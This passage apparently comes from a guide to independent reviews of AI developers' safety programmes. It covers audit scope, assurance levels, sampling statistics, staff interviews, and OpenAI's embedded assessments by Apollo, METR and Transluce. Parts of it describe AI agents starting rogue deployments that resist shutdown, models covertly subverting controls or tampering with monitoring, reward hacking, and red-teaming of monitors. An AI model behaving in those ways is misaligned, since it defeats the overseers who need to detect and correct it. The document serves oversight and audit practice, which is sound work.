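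Controls could have exposed Tarn's mistake. Tarn would have failed one that required the team to test a version of the model that had not learned to refuse dangerous questions, and another that required someone to read a sample of the answers marked wrong. But Homewood and colleagues expect the company, or a firm it hires, to write the controls before the review. A company that hasn't noticed a problem is unlikely to write a control for it, so an independent expert should check the list of controls before reviewers use it.

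Reviewers could also use a process maturity framework to grade how well developed each process is, often on a scale from 1 to 5. Homewood and colleagues give the example of forecasting when models will reach dangerous capabilities. A company at level 1 makes few or no forecasts, while a company at level 3 makes them consistently and uses them in its decisions. Homewood and colleagues leave this method out of all three approaches because a compliance review needs only one passing standard. It would be more useful in a review of competence, where the difference between adequate and excellent matters.

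A company can keep the whole review secret or, at the other extreme, publish a detailed report with the actions it plans to take. It can also promise to delay releases, training or internal use until it complies in every area. None of the three approaches includes such a promise. Homewood and colleagues worry that it would leave the company little flexibility and encourage it to rush out inadequate fixes. They also considered reviews triggered by events such as a release or a major incident, but did not include them in any of the three approaches.

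Companies can mix the three approaches, but some combinations waste money. An evaluation firm adds little if it can see only organisation charts and board minutes, and reviewers can't test detailed controls without detailed records.

The minimalist approach seems too weak to be much use to outsiders. They would learn only that accountants had read some high-level documents, and the company would not have to change anything. The approach could still be useful as a rehearsal. The comprehensive approach would provide good evidence of compliance, but reviewers of the whole programme also need to ask about competence, which Homewood and colleagues deliberately left for other work.

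### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can give. An audit at a high level can still find that a company's safeguards are poor. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and can rule out more ways their conclusions could be wrong.

| Level | Duration and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
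|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. Auditors test several versions of one system, with its filters on and off, and see some internal information. | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
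| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Auditors get partial access to the inner workings of key systems, full safety cases, decision records and interviews with staff in several departments. | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Auditors have full access to all models and can examine any system, process or decision. | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
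| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams use tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections. | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

Auditors can draw stronger conclusions at each higher level. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report having reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. An auditor would need to work at AAL-3 or above to state that there had been no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant for very high-stakes work, such as checking whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement on AI safety.

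Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that the most advanced developers could be defined as companies that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready during 2027 if investment began soon, but were unsure.

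They estimate, very loosely, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even that is small next to what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend, so cost alone is a poor reason for a leading developer to stop at AAL-1.

A review of a whole safety programme needs at least AAL-2, because an AAL-1 audit looks at company processes only as they apply to one system, and its conclusions soon go out of date. Readers should know that even at AAL-2, the auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

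A single level for an entire review can also mislead. Reviewers might have months of deep access to a company's tests for hacking but have to take its word about how it stores model weights. Their report should give a level for each question. Otherwise readers may assume that every finding is as well supported as the strongest one.

### What outside assessment adds to internal work

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outsiders can confirm the developer's own work, test its conclusions by other methods, or supply skills and staff that it lacks. The Forum calls these functions confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

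Assessors can confirm a developer's findings by repeating a test, examining whether its design measures the right thing, or following the whole argument from the results to the claim that the model is safe. They most often repeat tests whose results were surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Tarn's result of 71 per cent would be a natural choice because it is not far below its limit of 80. But a team that repeated the test on the same version of the model, with the same scoring script, would get about 71 per cent again and would not notice that the number was meaningless.

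For a robustness assessment, outsiders choose their own methods. They might write new biology tasks, test an unrestricted version of the model, or try to break its safeguards as an attacker would. Such an assessment could have revealed the ability that Tarn's test missed. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, with robustness work added for models close to it. This rule is weak because it relies on the company's own tests to judge how close a model is. Reviewers should therefore use different methods on at least a few models that the company considers harmless.

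Supplementing a developer's safety work is useful, but it is different from reviewing that work. A biologist who helps a developer design its tests is doing part of the safety work, and should not later judge whether the tests were good.

The Frontier Model Forum is right that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety processes but cannot replace them. Internal teams know the systems better and are there every day, while reviewers leave after a few weeks. A developer that cut its own safety staff because outsiders were coming would probably become less safe. But the Forum's members are developers, and its report lets developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look. The fact that outside assessments complement internal work doesn't settle who should make those decisions.

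### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a company-level scope with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessing each company's use of AI agents as a whole rather than one model. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on May 19, 2026, covers the period from February 16 to March 16. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

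METR's central question was whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR broke this down into whether the agents had the means to take harmful actions, a motive to attempt them, and the opportunity to succeed despite the company's safeguards. It also asked how well a rogue deployment could withstand attempts to find it and shut it down.

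Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces as it works through a problem). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR combined this with its own tests, public documents and the results of an exercise in which a METR staff member had tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company.

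METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its confidential facts METR could publish, and METR wrote a single public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Overall, METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

The narrow question made the exercise manageable. METR did not assess whether the companies had followed their safety frameworks or could stop outsiders from misusing their products, and it excluded the indirect undermining of human control. These exclusions were sensible for a pilot, but they mean that a favourable result would have provided little evidence about most of a safety programme.

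The terms gave the companies more control than a full review should. Any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR acknowledges that it offered this option partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. A board that commissions a review can prevent a silent withdrawal by announcing the review at the start and promising to disclose if it ends early.

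The report appeared nine weeks after the assessment window closed, and METR already expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months. Any review of AI will have some delay. A regular schedule helps, because each report only has to stay useful until the next one. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and now lists a second one for August to October.

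METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three subjects for later assessments:

- **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether its training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour.
- **Control:** whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **AI research and development:** how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

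Much of this follows from the first exercise, since alignment concerns motive and control concerns means and opportunity. The proposal gives more weight to training, which matters because a model that has learned to hide bad behaviour could pass the same tests as one that behaves well. The third subject helps reviewers judge how soon their findings will be out of date.

### When the developer proposes the scope

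OpenAI published its own proposal for outside assessors on September 22, 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the document names four areas to assess and seven principles for the work. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* also describes the areas, which are:

- safety cases for training, evaluation, internal use and release;
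- the most important safeguards, both inside the company and in its products;
- capabilities in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement;
- critical incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

The principles include clearly defined, agreed questions, transparent methods, and competent, independent assessors. Access should be proportionate and stay within legal, security and intellectual property limits. Assessors should publish responsibly and protect confidential information, and developers should get time to fix problems before publication.

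Constantin reports that assessors would check whether the evidence supports a safety case, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether training rewards deception. These questions are useful because they cover competence as well as compliance, and because they apply to models long before release, when problems are easier to fix.

The first and largest of the four areas starts from claims that OpenAI has chosen to make, so assessors have nothing to check if the company has written no safety case about a risk. As the two news reports describe them, none of the areas covers whether managers listen to warnings, whether the safety teams have enough people, or which research the company decided not to do. The fourth area depends heavily on who decides that an incident is "critical". OpenAI had already published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* in May 2026, so it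 has now advised outsiders on how to design their tests as well as on what to assess.

The assessments that OpenAI announced in November show that negotiation can narrow an assessment's scope. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI describes METR's assessment as less expansive than METR's own proposal. It adds that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo Research speaks to and withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a similar complaint from researchers, who say the programme falls far short of what the company promised.

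These limits don't make the assessments worthless. Apollo's scope is a good example of how to write clear questions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert the company's controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

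Evidence could refute each of these claims. For example, a single confirmed attempt in the company's logs would refute the third, though no sample of logs could fully prove it. Apollo has also promised to report which questions it could not assess, so readers will see some of the effects of OpenAI's limits.

A developer should be free to propose a scope, because it knows where its systems are complicated and which information is dangerous to share. The commissioning party should decide the final scope. It should publish the proposal next to the agreed version so that readers can see which questions the company added or tried to remove. The reviewers should also keep some time for subjects they choose after they arrive, since neither they nor the board will know in advance where all the problems are.

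### A sample scope for Tarn

Tarn's board could fit the scope of its 12-week review on one page. In this example, Tarn released four models and approved 40 internal deployments in the first half of the year.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Period | January 1 to June 30. The board announces the review on July 6. |
| Models | Every model Tarn trained, used internally or released in the period |
| Risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI agents escaping human control |
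| Question 1 | Did Tarn follow its safety framework when it released or deployed models? |
| Evidence and criteria | Records of all 4 releases and a random 20 of the 40 internal deployments, judged against the framework in force on each date |
| Question 2 | Were the biology and hacking tests good enough to inform those decisions? |
| Evidence and criteria | Transcripts, scoring code and new tests on unrestricted models, judged against requirements the experts write beforehand |
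| Question 3 | Do Tarn's safeguards and monitoring work as its safety cases claim? |
| Evidence and criteria | Attempts to defeat them and a sample of alerts, judged against the claims |
| Question 4 | Did staff warnings reach people who could act on them? |
| Evidence and criteria | 25 confidential interviews and the records of 10 warnings, judged by the specialist in organisational safety |
| Question 5 | Is any serious risk missing from Tarn's work? |
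| Evidence and criteria | The full list of safety projects and staff, compared with the three risks above |
| Exclusions | Chemical weapons, effects on users' mental health, physical security of data centres, and deliberate concealment by Tarn |
| Confidence | AAL-2 for questions 1 and 2; AAL-1 for the others |
| Changes | The lead can add questions. Only the board can remove one, in writing, and the report lists every change. |

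Ten people working for 12 weeks can do 120 person-weeks of work. The lead could set aside 10 for preparation, 20 for question 1, 30 for question 2, 20 for question 3, 10 for question 4 and 5 for question 5. That leaves 10 for unexpected problems and 15 for writing and checking the report. Question 2 would get the most time because the experts have to build and run new tests. At $1 million, the low end of the estimate for an AAL-2 audit, the review would cost about $8,300 per person-week, including travel and computing.

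Each exclusion should come with a reason. Tarn's team, for example, has no chemical weapons specialist, and it cannot rule out deliberate concealment without the much deeper access of AAL-3 or AAL-4. The board can then decide whether to add a specialist, order a separate review or accept the gap.

The reviewers should draft the main sentence of the report before the work begins, leaving blanks for the results. If the board wants a stronger sentence, it can still pay for more evidence. The completed sentence might be: "Between January 1 and June 30, Tarn followed its safety framework in all 4 releases and all 20 internal deployments we checked, and its hacking tests were good enough to inform those decisions, but its biology test was not."

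The reviewers could not claim from this evidence that Tarn's models are safe, or that all 40 internal deployments followed the framework. Suppose four of the 40 had lacked the required approval. A random sample of eight would have missed all four about 39 per cent of the time, and a sample of 20 about 5 per cent of the time. The larger sample is therefore worth the extra work if the board is worried about a habit of skipping approvals. But if only one had lacked approval, a sample of 20 would still have missed it half the time.

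## Gathering evidence inside the company

Once the board has settled the scope, the reviewers have to find out what happened at the company during the period under review, and most of the evidence is inside the company. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the failure behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this kind of work, but the point about procedures is hard to dispute, since testing a model cannot show whether, for example, a safety committee reads its papers.

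### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What reviewers can establish from it | What they still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and other documents | What the company intended to do on a given date | Whether anyone did it |
| Decision records | Who approved something, when, and what papers they had | Whether they read the papers, and what they said off the record |
| Incident logs | Which failures staff noticed, and what they did next | How many failures nobody noticed or reported |
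| Interviews | How people remember a decision, including what they never wrote down | Whether they remember correctly or are holding something back |
| Direct observation | How staff work while reviewers watch | How they work on other days |
| Rerun tests | Whether the company's result is repeatable | Whether the test measures the right thing |
| Staff surveys | How common an experience is among those who answer | Whether their opinions are correct, and what the others think |

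Reviewers should ask for each document's editing history as well as its final text. If Tarn last changed a safety case on July 7, the day after its board announced the review, the reviewers need the version the safety committee had in March.

Decision records are usually stronger evidence than later explanations, because staff wrote them at the time and for another purpose. A missing record may mean that nobody approved a release, or that somebody approved it in a chat message the company later deleted. Reviewers should report such cases as unproven and say how many there were.

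A company's incident log may be short because it has few failures or because it rarely looks for them. Reviewers can compare the log with incidents from other sources, such as users, security researchers or court papers. ITPro reports that when California sued OpenAI, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and OpenAI may define an incident differently. A reviewer could still look for each of the 80 in the company's log and ask about any that were missing.

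Observation works best on routine tasks. A reviewer might spend a whole shift beside the engineer who handles monitoring alerts and count how many the engineer closes without reading. Staff will be more careful than usual while being watched, so any bad habits that remain are probably common. Reviewers can also arrange a harmless false alarm with one senior manager and time the response.

Reviewers who survey staff have to consider who did not reply. Suppose 60 of Tarn's 200 technical staff answer a survey, and 45 of them (75 per cent) say that deadlines have cut safety tests short. Among all 200, the share could be anywhere from 22.5 per cent, if none of the others agree, to 92.5 per cent, if all of them do.

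### Checking one kind of evidence against another

Two pieces of evidence support each other only if they have different origins. Suppose the minutes of Tarn's safety committee record that the members reviewed the biology results before a release, and the committee's secretary confirms this in an interview. If the secretary also wrote the minutes, both pieces of evidence come from the same person. The reviewers could learn more from the computer log of who opened the results file. If only two of the seven members had opened it before the meeting, the reviewers should ask the other five what they relied on before reporting a finding. Those five may have read a printed copy, or they may have approved a number they did not understand.

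Different kinds of evidence can also answer different parts of a question. Tarn's testing plan might set aside three weeks for the biology test, while computing logs show that it ran for two days. A tester might then explain in an interview that the model arrived late and the release date did not move, and the survey could show whether other teams had the same problem. If the reviewers had only the logs, they might wrongly blame one tester's carelessness for a problem that exists across the company.

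Reviewers of an AI developer can check records in two directions, as accountants do. They can start from the list of approved releases and look for the test results behind each one, which catches approvals without evidence. They can also start from the server records of which models were running and look for each model's approval. This catches models that someone deployed without approval, which the first check would miss because they aren't on the list.

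Reviewers usually learn more from the main interviews if they have read the records first. A reviewer who knows that a test ended on a Friday evening can ask a manager what happened that weekend, and will get a more useful answer than by asking whether testing is thorough. But reviewers rarely know at first which records exist, so they need a few short conversations with junior staff in the first week.

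### How much a sample can show

Large developers make too many decisions for reviewers to read every file. If the reviewers pick files at random, they can calculate how likely they are to find a problem.

Suppose a share p of the company's decisions broke its policy, and the reviewers read n files. Each file is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n, and the reviewers find at least one breach with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 5 per cent of decisions broke the policy and the reviewers read 30 files, their chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79 per cent.

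This assumes that the reviewers recognise every breach they see. If they recognise only half, each file has a 2.5 per cent chance of containing a breach they notice, and their chance of finding at least one in 30 files falls to about 53 per cent. They could miss breaches because they are tired, the files are badly organised, or only a specialist would spot the fault.

If reviewers find no breach in n files, they can be 95 per cent confident that the breach rate, p, is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which makes np close to 3 when p is small. With 30 clean files, the upper bound is about 10 per cent, or 60 decisions at a company that made 600. If the reviewers recognise only half of all breaches, the bound doubles to about 20 per cent, or 120 decisions.

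| Files read | Chance of finding a breach if 5% of decisions are breaches | Same, if reviewers recognise half | Upper bound on the breach rate if all files are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 30% |
| 30 | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% | 3% |

The last column, like the 3/n rule, assumes that reviewers miss nothing. The table also assumes that the sample is a small part of the total. A team that reads 20 of Tarn's 40 internal deployments does better than the formula indicates, because each clean file it reads leaves fewer clean files among those still unread.

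Sampling is much weaker for rare events. If reviewers read 3,000 random transcripts of a company's internal AI agents and find no attempt to evade monitoring, the upper bound on the rate of attempts is 0.1 per cent. Up to 1,000 attempts in a million sessions would still be consistent with that result. To detect rare events, reviewers need software that searches every transcript, and they need to know how often it misses one.

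None of these calculations applies to files that the company picked. Suppose 300 of Tarn's 600 decisions broke its policy. A manager could still hand over 30 files from the other 300, and the reviewers would find nothing wrong, just as they would if there had been no breaches. Since a clean set is equally likely in both cases, the reviewers cannot infer anything about the breach rate from it.

Even an honest manager who wants to be helpful will choose complete, tidy files, and decisions made in a hurry tend not to leave such files. Hand-picked files are still useful for learning how the process is meant to work, and a breach found in one proves that at least one breach happened.

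Reviewers should therefore draw the sample themselves, from a list checked against the servers' records. A random sample from an incomplete list gives no information about the files the list omits. Reviewers should also record how many files the company cannot find. If Tarn produced only 27 of the 30 sampled files and the reviewers ignored the other three, the company would in effect have chosen the sample.

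Reviewers can also add files from risky areas, as accountants do. For example, they can read the file for every release that staff finished within a day of the deadline. They should report the results from these files separately from those of the random sample, because mixing the two would make the company's breach rate look higher than it is.

### Protecting the people who talk to reviewers

Some of the most important facts are never written down. A manager may have told a team to stop recording a concern, or a researcher may have given up on a test after twice being refused computing time. Reviewers learn about such things only if someone tells them, and an employee who criticises a safety decision could lose their job, valuable shares and the goodwill of future employers in a small field.

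Employees' fear of speaking up limits what reviewers learn, just as being bad at spotting breaches does. Tarn's scope includes 25 interviews. If one employee in ten knows about a warning that managers ignored, 25 randomly chosen interviewees will include at least one of them about 93 per cent of the time. If half of those who know are too afraid to say so, the chance that the reviewers hear about the warning falls to about 72 per cent. If managers choose the interviewees, the reviewers can't calculate that chance.

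Tarn's board could adopt these protections:

- The reviewers choose whom to interview, partly at random, and talk to enough people that nobody stands out.
- No manager or company lawyer attends, and the company gets no recording or notes.
- Any employee can contact the reviewers without telling the company, using a phone or computer that it does not control.
- The board promises in writing that nobody will suffer for talking, and lifts confidentiality agreements for conversations with the reviewers.
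- The reviewers leave out quotations and details that would identify a speaker.

Anonymity is hard to protect in a small team. If only three people built a test, the manager can guess who complained about it. The reviewers can try to confirm the complaint from records and then cite only the records. Before each interview, they should also explain the circumstances in which they would have to break a confidence, such as learning of an immediate danger.

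Companies have fair objections to confidential interviews. An employee may be mistaken, pursue an old quarrel or reveal a trade secret that has nothing to do with safety, and managers cannot answer an accusation they have never heard. Reviewers can address most of these objections by treating interviews as leads to check against other evidence, and by telling managers the substance of any serious claim before reporting it, without having to name the employee who made it.

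### Six days and 61 pages

Two exercises at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 were much more constrained. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. Mother Jones reports that they initially had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, so the three had at most 18 working days there between them.

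They acknowledged in their report that they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, and warned that the agents' judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Reviewers will probably have to use AI agents to read a large developer's transcripts, because no human team can read them all. They can estimate how much the agents miss by hiding, say, 40 transcripts with known problems among the rest. If the agents flagged 30 of them, the reviewers could estimate that the agents recognise about 75 per cent of similar problems, though perhaps fewer of the kinds nobody thought to plant. Human reviewers should also read a random sample of the transcripts the agents marked as harmless, and check the original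 record behind every claim they intend to publish. If possible, they should not rely only on the developer's own model to read records about that model.

METR and Redwood Research also piloted an embedded evaluation at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. CNA reports that each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards.

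OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system while the two researchers examined it, so they assessed the system as it stood on and before July 21. This was sensible because a fixed date stops staff from answering each criticism by pointing to a change they have just made. It also meant that the findings were partly out of date before the visit ended.

OpenAI received the full 61-page report. METR and Redwood published only a broad summary, on October 22, after agreeing that OpenAI could redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more openness in future. The public could therefore learn that two competent people had found real problems, but could not judge how thorough the review had been or how serious the remaining problems were.

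### OpenAI's four embedded assessments

In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for the first phase of its embedded assessments. They mostly concern alignment and the safeguards on models during training and internal use.

| Assessor | Question | Main evidence | Who learns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Training data and code, unfinished models, monitoring records, some staff | The public, in two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
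| Goodfire | What is happening inside models as they train, and how can OpenAI correct it? | The models' internal workings | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; some findings will be public |
| METR | What bad behaviour did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Unfinished models, transcripts, monitoring records | METR can publish its findings |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour? | Selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents, a few models | A committee of the board in full; the public in part |

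Apollo has the largest announced team, with six people for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they can see relevant code and data, as well as records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good answers. These records include the rewards and, where available, the model's reasoning. The team can also question checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. With these, Apollo could test whether a model became more deceptive after a particular change in its rewards, which nobody could learn from the finished model alone.

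The agreement limits Apollo to particular claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. This is a good rule, but Apollo may find it hard to enforce because it cannot read a withheld file to check whether OpenAI's reason is genuine.

OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo may speak to about confidential subjects, though Apollo can suggest names. NPR reports that if anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, they must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. This rule stops an overeager employee from revealing a secret, but it also prevents an employee who is not on the list from privately warning Apollo about a manager. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that formal conversations must also go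 on record and that the assessors work on OpenAI's equipment. An employee would need a lot of courage to criticise the company under these conditions.

The terms, as quoted by thezvi, also restrict what Apollo can publish from its conversations with staff. Apollo can publish such information only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests that the fact is true. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for nine days, Apollo could look for a nine-day gap in the records and publish what it found. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

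Attestation keeps rumours and honest mistakes out of the report, and it commits the company to a statement that a court or journalist may later test. But an attested fact is only as reliable as the company, and attestation gives OpenAI control over anything that Apollo can learn only by talking to staff. Asking for attestation may also expose the source. If only two of the people Apollo interviewed knew that the monitor was off, OpenAI's managers could easily work out who had mentioned it. Apollo can reduce this danger by searching for records first and asking about several facts at once.

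Transluce has published unusually complete terms for its review of OpenAI. Its staff were due to start six weeks on site in early December, after OpenAI had approved each person and checked for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They can use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and read the models' raw chains of thought. They can run some of their own tests on these models and examine selected tests that OpenAI gives its models after their initial training, including tests for "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task.

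Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR does not take money from AI companies either. Reports from the other two assessors should state as plainly who paid for the work.

OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce first takes disputes to a contact at OpenAI. It can then take them to senior executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If that is not enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly, so directors can hear about a serious refusal even if executives object.

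The committee will also receive the unredacted report. The public version may not contain results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use. Outsiders could read that a released model rarely deceives its users but learn nothing about a stronger one that Transluce tested in the same week. Transluce can at least say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do after their summer pilot. It intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access.

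METR has more freedom to choose its methods. OpenAI has agreed to let METR set its own priorities and pick its searches and experiments, within the chosen training run and the agreed resources. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run. If it samples at random, it can use the arithmetic above, but its estimates will apply only to that run. METR and OpenAI have also made a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, in which METR would again try to defeat the company's monitoring. Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for leaving METR's "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" undefined.

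Goodfire's work is closer to help than to review. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Its researchers will use their own software to monitor training, find faults and help correct them, and their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi compares this to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's researchers would be poor judges of any part of the training they had helped to repair, even if their work is excellent and makes OpenAI's models safer.

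### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' reply

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An assessor might therefore see that a committee approved a model, for example, but miss the messages in which engineers argued against it.

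OpenAI has given several reasons for these limits. It can withhold information from Apollo to protect security and intellectual property. CNA reports that AI companies more broadly fear evaluators could take confidential information to rivals. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging important safety claims.

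Security is a strong reason to withhold model weights and the details of new training methods, because an assessor rarely needs a copy of either and a stolen copy could do great harm. It is a weaker reason to refuse staff interviews or access to old messages, since a company can protect that information in less restrictive ways. OpenAI could let assessors search Slack on its own premises, exclude private and legal conversations, and give them a list of the excluded channels. In the summer it gave two outsiders access to internal code on devices that stayed in the building.

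The lack of a standard is a reason to begin cautiously and publish the terms, but it does not justify access so much narrower than Altman promised. Six METR employees have had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams since October, without waiting for a standard. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's set of minimum conditions, was also available, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under.

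ITPro reports that OpenAI describes the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord. That may well be true, because the accord calls for much less than employee-level access. thezvi and the critics would still be right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. But thezvi welcomes the assessments because OpenAI chose credible organisations and nobody forced it to.

The disagreement over access became public in early December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complaining that OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". According to Infobae, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company initially planned to give. Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with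 its transcripts, its monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions during the talks.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Six people could spend months studying the records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and could learn whether that run rewarded deception. But Apollo also agreed to assess whether models tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use, which it can only do with records of that use. Chen's answer depends on what "at first" means, since OpenAI had said in November that Apollo would work in two stages. Neither man has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. Nightingale has already concluded that the access is insufficient, and expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

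A more detailed agreement could have prevented much of this dispute. For each question, it should list the minimum evidence the assessors need and the company's deadline for providing it. For Apollo's question about internal use, the minimum might be a complete list of the models staff used between two dates, random samples of their transcripts, and every alert from the monitors. If the company missed the deadline, the assessors would record the question as unanswered and could spend their remaining weeks on the others.

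## Testing compliance with commitments and law

Reviewers need to know exactly what the company promised before they can specify the evidence they need. Establishing this is slow because developers spread their promises over several documents, revise them during the year, and mix firm duties with hopes in the same paragraph.

### From a promise to a test

The procedure has six steps:

1. List every commitment in force during the period, with its start and end dates.
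2. Split each commitment into statements that are either true or false.
3. For each statement, write down what evidence would show that the company kept it, and what would show that the company broke it.
4. Collect the evidence and test the statement.
5. Grade the statement.
6. Send the company the draft grades and the evidence, and give it a fixed time to reply, such as ten working days.

The list should cover more than the safety framework. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to keep to the safeguards as described in its risk reports, or to track and report any changes. Reviewers can therefore test each described safeguard as a commitment. They should also list factual claims in system cards and blog posts, such as a claim that the company monitors all its internal agents. The Midas Project, an advocacy group, tracks changes to developers' policies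 on a public dashboard, described in its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Reviewers can use the dashboard to find wording that a company has since replaced, and then ask the company for the original document.

A single paragraph of a commitment can contain several duties that reviewers can test separately. Anthropic's paragraph on staff reports of noncompliance contains nine, from documenting each report to protecting the person who made it. It also says Anthropic "may" tell the public about a serious breach. Reviewers should leave such sentences out of the count because they permit an action without requiring it.

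If reviewers specify in advance what evidence would show compliance, they are less likely to accept whatever the company produces. For example, Anthropic must update its board every quarter on reports of noncompliance, and a dated board paper for each quarter would show that it had done so. If a quarter has no paper and the only evidence is a director's memory of a conversation, the reviewers should grade that quarter "unproven".

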